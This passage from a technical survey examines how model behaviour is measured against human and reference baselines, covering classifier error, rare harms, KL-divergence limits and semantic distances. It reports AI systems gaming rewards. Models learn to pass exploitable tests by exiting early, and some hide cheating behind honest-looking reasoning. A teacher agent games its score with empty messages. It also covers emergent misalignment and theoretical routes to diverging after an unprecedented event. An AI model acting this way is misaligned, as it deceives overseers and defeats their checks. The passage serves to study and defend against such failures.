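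An evaluator may not care about tiny changes in a model's behaviour. Changing only the sampling settings moved Llama 3 a distance of 0.0038 from its usual behaviour, so the researchers used that figure as a tolerance. They then fine-tuned the model on five sets of ordinary tasks, such as classification and describing code, and its average toxicity rose. At low tolerances, the test detected all five fine-tuned versions in each of 24 runs of 4,000 samples. One version was more toxic than a Llama 3 model deliberately trained to refuse less.

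The translation experiment scored replies with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The tolerance was 0.0072, the distance between Llama 3 with a plain prompt and Llama 3 with worked examples in the prompt. The examples raised its average BLEU from 0.168 to 0.177. Aya-23-8B, a multilingual model, averaged 0.297, and the test distinguished it from plain Llama 3 in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples. With larger models, worked examples raised the score about as much as switching to Aya did, so the tolerance was much higher, at 0.0604. The test found no difference above that tolerance in ten runs of up to 600 samples.

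A tolerance is meaningful only for a specific network and sample size. For the more altered toxicity models, the estimated distance kept growing until the network had trained on all the prompts. A regulator who wrote "ε = 0.01" into a rule would therefore also need to specify the network and the sample size.

### Human answers in place of one model

The test works the same way with human answers in place of the baseline model's, because it only uses pairs of scores. But an evaluator can't quickly collect another 2,000 human answers, so the test may run out of data before it gives a result. The answers must also come from enough different people, because twenty answers from one person carry less information about people in general than one answer from each of twenty people.

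The tolerance ε also has to be set differently. No model matches people exactly, so if ε were zero, the test would eventually flag every model, given enough data and a classifier that detects the difference. A sensible tolerance is the distance between two groups of people, measured with the same classifier and the same number of answers.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured a baseline distance between human samples, using questionnaire scores rather than texts. Eighty-five people had completed two psychological scales, and language models simulated their answers under 252 combinations of model, settings, prompt and personal information. For the baseline, Cummins rescaled the human scores by each scale's range, randomly split them into halves 2,000 times, and computed W₁ between the halves.

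| Scale | Between human halves | Between models and people, mean | Middle 95% of model configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a just world | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Gut feelings about two ethnic groups | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

The human baseline is probably too high, because each half had only 42 or 43 people and small samples differ more by chance. At the full sample size, the baseline would be nearer 0.035. Even so, some configurations came as close to people as the human halves did to each other.

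These close matches are weaker evidence of human-like behaviour than they appear. How well a configuration matched people on one scale barely correlated with how well it matched them on the other (0.12). A similar distribution also didn't mean that the right simulated people got the high scores, as the best rank correlation between simulated and real participants was only 0.40. Similarly, if people refuse 10% of requests because those requests are dangerous, a model that refuses a random 10% has a distance of zero on a refusal classifier. Comparing refusal rates separately for dangerous and harmless requests would reveal the difference.

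### What classifier errors do to the gap

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of other texts that it correctly leaves alone. The observed rate then follows from the true rate θ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) · θ + (1 − specificity).

Suppose people show a behaviour in 1% of texts and a model shows it in 3%, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. The classifier would then flag 2.88% of the human texts and 4.64% of the model texts. The measured gap is 1.76 percentage points, which is the true gap of 2 points multiplied by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (0.90 + 0.98 − 1 = 0.88).

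| | True labels | Observed labels | Observed as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.020 | 0.0176 | 0.88 |
| Ratio of the model's rate to people's | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.54 |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.0132 | 0.0047 | 0.36 |
| Chi-squared | 0.040 | 0.011 | 0.27 |

False positives hardly reduce total variation, but they remove most of the signal from the measures that respond to ratios. Chi-squared divergence is the most sensitive of these measures to rare harms and also the most affected by false positives. With the best possible bets, the auditing test needs about 1,390 prompts to tell these two sources apart instead of 560.

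The formula also runs backwards. The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true rate as

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Here the correction turns 2.88% back into 1%. But the evaluator has to estimate the error rates from a human-labelled sample, and a small mistake in the specificity has a large effect when the behaviour is rare. With an assumed specificity of 97.5% instead of 98%, the same 2.88% becomes 0.43%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when the classifier does little better than chance.

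### Errors that differ between people and models

If a classifier's error rates differ between human and model text, they can create a false gap between the two or reverse a real one. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful texts from either source, but wrongly flags 5% of harmless human texts, perhaps because people use more slang, and only 2% of harmless model texts. If 1% of human texts and 3% of model texts are actually harmful, it flags 5.85% of human texts and 4.64% of model texts, so the model looks less harmful than people even though its true rate is higher.

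*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives a general rule for the error in the measured gap between two sources. If a classifier has false-positive rate α and false-negative rate β on a source whose true rate is p, it misstates that rate by α(1 − p) − βp. The error in the gap is the difference between the two sources' errors, which a single accuracy figure for all the texts together does not measure.

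Crayton shows the problem across prompts rather than between people and models. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, with or without pressure from the user, and an automatic scorer flagged the answers that made things up. Over 288 answers, the scorer's F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, was 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. These extremes are 1 error in 38 answers and 7 in 21, and a statistical test did not rule out equal rates. A second audit, with 300 matched cases per prompt, gives firmer evidence. One kind of pressure raised fabrication by 9.3 percentage points according to the scorer, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels, and the smaller rise could be chance. The reference labels came from another language model, so the audit measures disagreement between two automatic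 scorers.

Correcting each source separately is possible in principle. Crayton tried it on a different contrast, using 48 audited answers per prompt, and got an estimate of 3.2 points (95% interval −14.6 to 19.7). Labelling the compared texts directly was more useful.

### Language models as judges

Many recent studies use a language model as the behavioural classifier, because it can follow a written definition of almost any behaviour. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied models' excessive efforts to protect the user's self-image. They collected 3,027 personal questions with human answers, had eight models answer the same questions, and used GPT-4o to label every answer for four behaviours.

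| Behaviour | People | Models, average | KL(Q‖P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user without criticism | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Uses hedged, indirect language | 0.20 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| Suggests only coping, not changing the situation | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Accepts the user's assumptions | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.23 |

Three annotators labelled 150 examples per behaviour, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority in more than 83% of cases. Its errors therefore can't fully explain most of the gaps. If people and models reassured users equally often, GPT-4o's error rates on human and model answers would have to add up to at least 54%, an average of 27% per source. For accepting assumptions, the required average is only 15%, so errors that fell mostly on one side could account for that gap, even if the validation sample was split evenly between human and model answers.

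A classifier can make more errors on one model's text than on another's. In *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini both agreed with human scores more closely when judging GPT-5 Mini's answers than when judging Gemini's. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, GPT-4o was both the judge and one of the eight models studied.

A human-human baseline raises the same difficulty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to judge whether pairs of points from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study used these rates to correct its results, including those for pairs of human reviewers, but the labelled sample contained no human-human pairs. The correction for those pairs therefore depends on the model being equally accurate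 on them.

Judges can also be far less sensitive than this. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026), which checks the conversations of agents that carry out transactions, had a sensitivity of about 0.2. In an illustrative calculation, a reported defect rate of 10% would correspond to a true rate of 29% to 56%. The judge reported no defects in one set of conversations, which leaves the true number almost entirely unknown.

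### Behaviours too rare to appear

Even a perfect classifier can miss a behaviour that is absent from the sample. If n independent texts contain no case, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Finding no cases in 3,000 samples is therefore still consistent with a rate of about 0.1%. In the running example of a disaster that people produce one time in a million, a model could produce it a thousand times as often and still have a 5% chance of showing no cases in the sample. If the classifier's sensitivity is 0.9, the upper limit on the rate rises to 0.11%, and if it is 0.2, the limit rises to 0.5%.

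The auditing test has a similar floor. Each bet can at most double the wealth, and four doublings reach only 16, so at least five disasters must appear before the wealth can reach 20. At one disaster per thousand prompts, that takes around 5,000 prompts.

False positives make a larger sample less helpful. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1% of items break the rules, roughly half the items flagged by a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate are false positives. People can check the flagged texts by hand because there are few of them. An evaluator can also oversample texts rated as risky by a model that needs little compute, then weight each text by the inverse of its probability of selection.

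None of this helps much with estimating human rates. If people show a behaviour in one text in a million, an evaluator would need about a million human texts to expect a single case. For such rare behaviours, setting an absolute limit on the model's rate is more practical than measuring its distance from the human rate.

### Counting linguistic features

Some classifiers, such as the grammatical features behind the kernel distance of Nieth and colleagues, need no judgment about meaning. Every feature has a name, so the researchers can see what produces a distance. All seven models used longer words than people did in every register and sounded less personally involved in conversation. The models' texts also varied less than the human ones in four of the five registers.

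Prompting has little effect on the result. Five versions of the conversation prompt gave distances with correlations of at least 0.985, and showing a model up to three human examples never brought its distance within the human-human baseline. A simple linear classifier on the same counts separated human from model texts with 92% to 99% accuracy within each register, so the distance does not depend on subtle combinations of features.

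El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, tested how far such patterns carry over across 30 models and 10 kinds of text, using 284 features. Most features, except measures of lexical richness (variety of vocabulary), were useful only for some models or kinds of text.

Their results also show the risk of using fixed thresholds. When they trained and tested one classifier on all models and kinds of text, its AUROC was 0.969 and its F1 score, averaged over the human and model classes, was 0.83. On combinations where both the model family and the kind of text were new, the AUROC fell only to 0.951, but the F1 score dropped to 0.60. The scores still ranked texts well, but the cut-off between "human" and "model" was often in the wrong place. A toxicity threshold tuned on older models could fail in the same way,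 changing the label frequencies even if the behaviour stayed the same.

Grammatical counts are reliable and hard to dispute, but they have little to do with safety. For example, "add ammonia" and "avoid ammonia" have the same grammar. Nieth and colleagues note that the text closest to human writing need not be factually correct.

### Only the behaviours on the list

A classifier distance measures only the behaviours that someone chose to classify. A model can match people on toxicity, refusal and flattery while it gives wrong drug doses or inserts security flaws into code. A detector trained to tell human from model text, like the discriminators that estimate divergences between occupancy measures, doesn't need a list of behaviours, but it responds to harmless differences in style as readily as to harmful behaviour.

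Two classifiers can give different results even for a named behaviour such as bias. In the training loop described earlier, where a small model learned repeatedly from its own biographies, Proskurina and colleagues also tested a version in which the model wrote each biography from three human examples. After five rounds, the gap in how well the model recognised men's and women's professions was 13.5, close to its starting value of 13.2, but a broader measure of social bias had risen by 40%.

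Testing more behaviours takes relatively few extra samples, since the same texts can go through every classifier. Richter and colleagues suggest running the tests in parallel with a standard correction. For 20 behaviours and an overall false-alarm probability of 5%, the correction raises each test's threshold from 20 to 400. This doubles the logarithm of the threshold, so each test needs about twice as many prompts. Writing the classifiers is harder. Richter and colleagues point out that deception and deliberate underperformance may not be visible in a single prompt and reply, and that a backdoor, which changes behaviour only after a secret trigger, may never show up in ordinary prompts.

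### Distance without direction

Suppose people lie in 10% of their answers to some set of questions, one model never lies, and another lies in 20% of its answers. Both models have a total variation distance of 0.10 from people. KL(Q‖P), where Q is the model's distribution and P is people's, is worse because it places the honest model farther from people, at 0.105 nats compared with 0.044 for the dishonest one. A limit of 0.05 nats would reject the honest model and accept the dishonest one.

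In the translation experiment, the test gave a positive result because Aya translated better than Llama 3, and it would have given the same result for a model that translated much worse.

The natural reply is that choosing the classifiers supplies the direction. Someone who builds a lie detector already knows that fewer lies are better, and can limit the signed difference q − p instead of its size. For scores where higher means more harmful, the one-sided version of W₁ is

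∫ max(0, F_P(s) − F_Q(s)) ds,

which counts only movement towards more harm. The auditing test can become one-sided too, if φ may bet only that the changed model is more harmful. The protection against false alarms still holds.

This approach works for lies and toxic replies, but a limit on distance from human text was attractive partly because it was supposed to protect against harms that nobody had specified. Here the evaluator has to name each behaviour and say which direction is good, so human text supplies only the threshold.

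For other behaviours, people disagree about whether a model should do more or less than humans do. Refusing too often makes a model useless, but refusing too rarely makes it dangerous, so an evaluator may want a distance that counts departures from sensible people in both directions. The right direction is even harder to settle for reassurance. Cheng and colleagues do not treat the human answers as correct, and they note that some users come to a model because it is gentler than other people. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more, although flattery made them less inclined to act for others' benefit. An evaluator who let users choose the direction would therefore have moved the models farther from human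 answers and made users less inclined to help others.

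## What a limit on token-probability divergence guarantees and what it lets through

A limit on the KL divergence from a reference policy bounds how far a trained system can raise the probability of any event. The bound covers harms that nobody has thought of, so it doesn't require a list of behaviours.

### How far a budget can amplify an event

Take any event, such as a reply that contains working instructions for making a poison. Suppose the reference policy produces it with probability p and the trained system with probability q. Sorting all texts by whether the event happens is a mapping with two outcomes. By the data-processing inequality, the KL over those two outcomes can't exceed the KL over the texts. If the system has a total budget of K nats, then

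q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

If p is zero, the left side is infinite for any q above zero, so an event that is impossible under the reference stays impossible. Setting q to 1 leaves ln(1/p) ≤ K, so an event can become certain only if p is at least e^(−K), which is about 1 in 22,000 for a limit of 10 nats. Setting q to one half gives a minimum p of about e^(−2K)/4, or about 1 in 2 billion for the same limit.

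A system can reach these limits by multiplying the probability of every text that contains the event by one factor and the probability of every other text by a smaller one. For a disaster that the reference produces one time in a million, the limits are as follows.

| KL budget, nats | Highest probability the disaster can reach |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 76% |
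| 13.82 | 100% |

Even if the disaster were a million times rarer, at one in a trillion, a divergence limit of 10 nats would allow its probability to reach 39%.

The system can use the entire 10-nat limit on one token of a 1,000-token reply, even though the limit averages only 0.01 nats per token. It could open every reply with a word that the reference would use there one time in 22,000, such as a word of agreement where the reference would refuse, and then follow the reference exactly for the other 999 tokens without adding to the divergence.

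### Bounds on average scores

A KL budget also limits how far a system can raise an average score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, give a short proof for a score R that follows a normal distribution under the reference, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It starts from a general inequality, which holds for any function f of the text:

average of f under the system ≤ K + ln(average of e^f under the reference).

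If f = t(R − μ) for any positive t, the last term is t²σ²/2. Dividing by t then shows that the average score can rise by at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). When K is 10 nats, no system can raise the average score by more than 4.5 standard deviations, whether the score measures helpfulness or harm.

The bound relies on extreme values being very rare under a normal distribution. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that no such bound exists for heavy-tailed scores, whose extreme values are much more common. Suppose the reference exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1, so that its average score is 2. A system that exceeds a million once in 100,000 times, instead of once in a trillion, has an average score of about 22, yet its KL from the reference is only 0.00015 nats.

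Kwa and colleagues apply this to a reward that equals the true value of a text plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model, but are no more useful than that model. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty makes the policy more and more useful.

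The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested (models that predict which texts people prefer) seemed to be light-tailed. One of them, Starling 7B, gave 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model scores that were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The Llama model would almost never write the exact sequence that scored best, so producing it 1% of the time would have meant a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from that model, and it would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A KL limit is therefore very effective against a single string of gibberish, but much less effective against a broad kind of text that the reference model sometimes writes. Kwa and colleagues caution that real reward errors are probably not independent of true value.

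### Close to the imitator, far from the person

All these bounds compare the system with its reference, which is usually a model that imitates people. Cohen and colleagues show that a system can be close to the imitator, and the imitator close to the person, while the system is infinitely far from the person. For any ε between 0 and 1:

- A trusted person never takes some action. The imitator and the system both take it with probability ε/2.
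- KL(system‖imitator) is then 0 and KL(person‖imitator) is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. But KL(system‖person) is infinite, because the system does something that the person never does.

Training an imitator on human data makes KL(person‖imitator) small, but this divergence barely penalises the imitator for giving a little probability to things people never do. If the imitator gives such an action a probability of 1 in 22,000, KL(person‖imitator) rises by only 0.000045 nats. A system allowed to diverge from the imitator by up to 10 nats can then take that action every time.

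### Events without precedent

A better imitator would not necessarily solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about an ideal one, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people act. Each hypothesis is a program, and its initial weight halves with every extra bit of length. The imitator then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes people. The argument has four steps:

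1. Choose an event that has never happened and that has a short description.
2. For every program that predicts people's actions, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then pursues the highest possible score.
3. Past observations can't separate the two programs, since the event has never happened. If the longer one has Δ extra bits, its weight is still at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the shorter one.
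4. When the event happens, the imitator must therefore give a weight of at least 2^(−Δ) to the possibility that people will now pursue the highest score. A system can do so itself at a cost of no more than 0.69 nats per extra bit.

The system can imitate people until the unprecedented event happens, which adds no divergence, and then diverge up to the limit. The divergence added by switching does not depend on how safely people behaved or on how much data the imitator saw. With more data, the simplest events are no longer unprecedented, but there are always others to come, such as the arrival of a time step with a short description. The complexity of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

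The theorem gives an upper limit on the divergence needed for high-scoring behaviour, so it doesn't show that a limit of 10 nats is too generous. Ten nats is only about 14 bits, and a program that searches for such behaviour is surely longer. The danger is greater for an agent that runs for a long time under a per-token limit. At 0.01 nats per token, 100,000 tokens allow 1,000 nats, or more than 1,400 bits. The theorem also concerns an imitator that no computer can run exactly, and it implies danger only if the highest-scoring behaviour is harmful.

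### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model. The pretrained model Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and a second system learned to play the teacher. The teacher's reward was how positive a small classifier rated the student's replies, and its reference policy was Mixtral itself. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. A fixed penalty per token either failed to restrain the teacher once it found a rewarding strategy or stopped it from learning at all, so the researchers built a network that could not exceed a set KL budget per conversation.

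With a divergence limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, and the classifier gave each one a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more reward, into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher used nearly all the allowed divergence on moving towards empty messages and succeeded only part of the time. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because once a conversation contains several empty turns, Mixtral itself predicts more of them.

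OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo compared pairs of transcripts, and the table shows how often it chose the teacher with the larger budget. The untrained teacher, Mixtral, has a budget of zero.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats against untrained | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against untrained | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations and kept the total KL budget the same, which halved the average KL per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, since more of the conversation came after the switch. It should have fallen if the average determined how strange the teacher's behaviour was. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track total KL rather than KL per token.

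They also doubt that even one in 22,000 of the teaching conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to an anxious student. If they are right, a teacher that always did this would be more than 10 nats from the people in the data, however close it was to Mixtral. Their guess is plausible, but they did not measure it. The experiment had only six usable training runs and a crude reward, and silence is a mild failure. It still shows how a short burst of divergence can lead to a simple behaviour that the imitator then continues.

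### A different divergence or a different reference

Total variation would be a worse limit. A limit of 0.01 lets the system do something 1% of the time that the reference would never do. A system that maximizes its expected score would put all of the added probability on the highest-scoring actions, because moving it there from any other action raises the score without increasing total variation from the reference.

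Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference instead. Their "pessimistic" imitator keeps every hypothesis about people that still has enough weight, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those hypotheses gives it. Suppose two hypotheses remain:

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
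| Pessimistic imitator | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.9, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.1. Any system with a finite KL from the imitator now gives action C zero probability. More generally, if the correct hypothesis is among those that remain, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. A system's KL from the imitator is then at least as large as its KL from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second.

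Requests for help become rare over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But nobody knows how to build this imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it. They hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the group might not include a relevant hypothesis.

An imitator can also be too sure of itself in unfamiliar situations. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose reference policy was a neural network that had learned from expert demonstrations. It predicted a normal distribution over movements, and its standard deviation σ₀ shrank towards zero in situations that the experts had never been in. The KL penalty includes the term

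(difference between the two means)² / 2σ₀²,

so a difference of 0.1 costs 0.5 nats when σ₀ is 0.1 and 50 nats when it is 0.01. The penalty held the robots to the network's poor guesses in exactly the situations where it knew least. A reference whose uncertainty grew away from the demonstrations fixed the problem. It also gave more probability to actions that no expert would take, and a system that maximises a flawed score can exploit that.

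### KL and over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when a system earns an ever higher reward from an imperfect reward model while its true performance falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a large reward model that stood in for human judges. Its choices between pairs of texts trained smaller "proxy" reward models, and GPT-3 models then optimised the proxy scores. With d for the square root of KL from the initial model, the score from the large model followed

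d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. Best-of-n sampling draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods, the true score rises at first and later falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the second formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality.

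These curves relate KL to true performance within one method and do not carry over to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how strongly two methods have optimised. Methods with the same KL can also differ in safety. Choosing the best of 60,000 replies gives a KL of about 10 nats and makes any event at most 60,000 times as likely. It would raise an event with a probability of 1 in 2 billion to at most 0.003%, whereas another policy with the same KL could raise it to 50%.

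In experiments by Gao and colleagues, adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the true score at a given KL divergence. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early, though they note that this result may depend on their training settings.

The useful divergence budget depends on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They found that with a budget of K and M comparisons, the true gain grows roughly with the square root of K or of ln M, whichever is smaller. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. A budget much above ln M therefore adds risk without benefit. Ignoring constants, the useful budget grows only from about 7 nats for a thousand comparisons to 14 for a million.

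### KL and forgetting

When a model learns a new task, it often gets worse at old ones. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets. They took a small network that had learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even and to recognise clothing, trained it further on the digits alone, and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting was explained by each of the many predictors they tested.

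| Change from the original network | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL(original‖retrained) | 0.96 |
| KL(retrained‖original) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Internal activations, the closest thing here to embeddings, predicted forgetting much less well than KL did. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained the network on correct answers chosen to minimise KL. The network forgot less this way than with any other method, which suggests that KL is more than a by-product of forgetting.

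The relationship is weaker in language models. When a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters was trained on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, so KL explained about 27% of the variation, and a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. Each of its KL estimates used 100 examples, so noise may have weakened the correlation.

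Both studies of language models used KL(original‖retrained), the reverse of the direction a safety limit normally uses. They also measured forgetting mostly on tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, and a model that keeps all of these abilities can still use them to do harm.

### KL and misbehaviour

Training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a KL penalty towards the original model prevents it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four such datasets. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o mini judged misaligned.

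| Training data | Unrelated questions: no penalty | With KL penalty | Questions like the training data: no penalty | With KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty on token-probability divergence removed at least 90% of the misbehaviour on unrelated questions, but only 31% to 62% on questions like the training data. This is probably because training directly rewards misbehaviour on questions like the training data, while its spread to other topics does little to improve the training objective. A penalty on changes in the model's internal activations had almost no effect on either kind of misbehaviour.

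The KL penalty also blocked some harmless learning. When arithmetic symbols were given new meanings, the penalised model solved at most 1% of the problems, compared with 30% to 38% without a penalty. But the penalised model did slightly better than the unpenalised one at answering questions in Faroese. Mixing a small amount of carefully chosen safe data into the training reduced the broad misbehaviour about as much as the penalty did and let the model learn both tasks. Kaczér and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding by Soligo and co-workers that a little further training without the penalty brings the broad misbehaviour back. Each score in the table comes from a single run at one penalty strength, so the study shows that the penalty works but not how misbehaviour varies with KL.

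The effect of a KL limit also depends on the reference model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compares the token probabilities that three versions of a Qwen model assign to a harmful answer, in which the model wishes it could kill dangerous people. The version trained to be a safe assistant assigns the answer a very low probability. After further training on insecure code, that version assigns it a probability similar to the original pretrained model's. If this is typical, a misaligned model can be close to the original pretrained model, so a KL limit should use the safe assistant as its reference.

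A penalty gives less protection when misbehaviour earns a higher reward. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models on programming tasks with exploitable tests. A program could pass, for example, by exiting before any test failed. The instructions described these tricks and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat at most of the penalty strengths tested. Weaker penalties made cheating appear sooner and led to somewhat more misalignment elsewhere, but not consistently. One model with 7 billion parameters averaged a misalignment score of 4.0% with no penalty and 4.3% with the strongest penalty in the main comparison.

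The stronger penalty may also have made cheating harder to detect. In two pairs of runs, models under the stronger penalty more often wrote reasoning that appeared to solve the problem honestly and then submitted a cheating program. Golechha and colleagues treat this result as tentative because they had few runs. A penalty summed over tokens would encourage this behavior, since a model can keep its long reasoning close to the reference and diverge mainly on the few tokens that carry out the cheat.

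## Replacing the token-probability penalty with a semantic one

A KL penalty discourages new wording as well as new behaviour. If the penalty measured distance in meaning instead, the system could rephrase freely and still stay near the reference. However, a distance that stays small under paraphrase may also stay small when the system occasionally produces harmful text.

### A paraphrase and a rare harm

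Two hypothetical models share a reference policy that, for every question, uses one wording 99.9% of the time and an equivalent wording 0.1% of the time. One of them, the rewording model, always uses the rarer wording. In this example, the encoder places the two wordings 0.12 units apart, the distance for the closest faithful rewrite in Frias's audit (a cosine similarity of 0.993).

The rarely harmful model writes exactly as the reference does, except that it produces a harmful text once in 1,000 texts and the reference does so once in a billion. Harmful texts lie one unit away from ordinary ones. For this model,

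KL = 0.001 · ln(0.001/10⁻⁹) + 0.999 · ln(0.999/(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 0.0138 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.013

Chi-squared = 0.001²/10⁻⁹ + 0.999²/(1 − 10⁻⁹) − 1 ≈ 1,000

W₁ = (0.001 − 10⁻⁹) · 1 ≈ 0.001.

For the rewording model, KL is ln(1/0.001), chi-squared is 1/0.001 − 1, and W₁ is 0.999 · 0.12.

| Measure | Rewording model | Rarely harmful model |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the reference | 6.9 | 0.013 |
| Chi-squared | 999 | 1,000 |
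| Largest probability ratio | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| W₁ | 0.12 | 0.001 |

The rewording model is about 540 times as far away as the rarely harmful one under KL, and still 120 times as far away under W₁. The order would reverse only if the encoder placed the two wordings within 0.001 units of each other, which requires a cosine similarity above 0.9999995.

Chi-squared responds equally strongly to the harm and the rewording. The largest probability ratio ranks the harmful model first only because the rarer wording is not very rare. If the reference were evenly split between two synonyms at 20 places in an answer, a model that always made the same choices would reach a ratio of 2²⁰, also about a million.

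Chi-squared over the labels "harmful" and "harmless" would separate the models, giving 0 for one and 1,000 for the other, but it needs an almost perfect classifier. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would reduce the 1,000 to 0.001.

### When semantic distance bounds harm

The earlier bound on the rise in average harm, L · W₁, holds only if harm changes by at most L per unit of embedding distance. If h(x) is the harm done by text x, from 0 to 1, and d(x, y) is the embedding distance between two texts, the condition is

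|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y) for all texts x and y.

The condition fails to be useful when a small edit makes a harmless text harmful. If the edit moves the embedding by δ, then L is at least 1/δ, and a system with a W₁ limit of w can make the edit in a share w/δ of its texts. Three edits show what this means in practice:

- **A negated instruction.** Frias's change from "withhold" to "administer" moved the embedding by 0.28.
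- **A changed dose.** Adeola's near-copies with one wrong fact can stand in for this. Their average cosine similarity to the original was 0.992, a distance of 0.126.
- **One altered line of code.** In a Python program that fetches data from a server, changing "verify=True" to "verify=False" turns off the check of the server's identity. Suppose the program has 100 lines of equal length, the encoder averages token vectors, and the edit moves that line's average by a full unit. The program's embedding then moves by 0.01, ignoring any effect on the other lines' vectors.

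| Edit | Distance moved | Smallest possible L | Share of texts a system could edit if W₁ may reach 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated instruction | 0.28 | 3.6 | 43% |
| Changed dose | 0.126 | 7.9 | 95% |
| One line in 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 100% |

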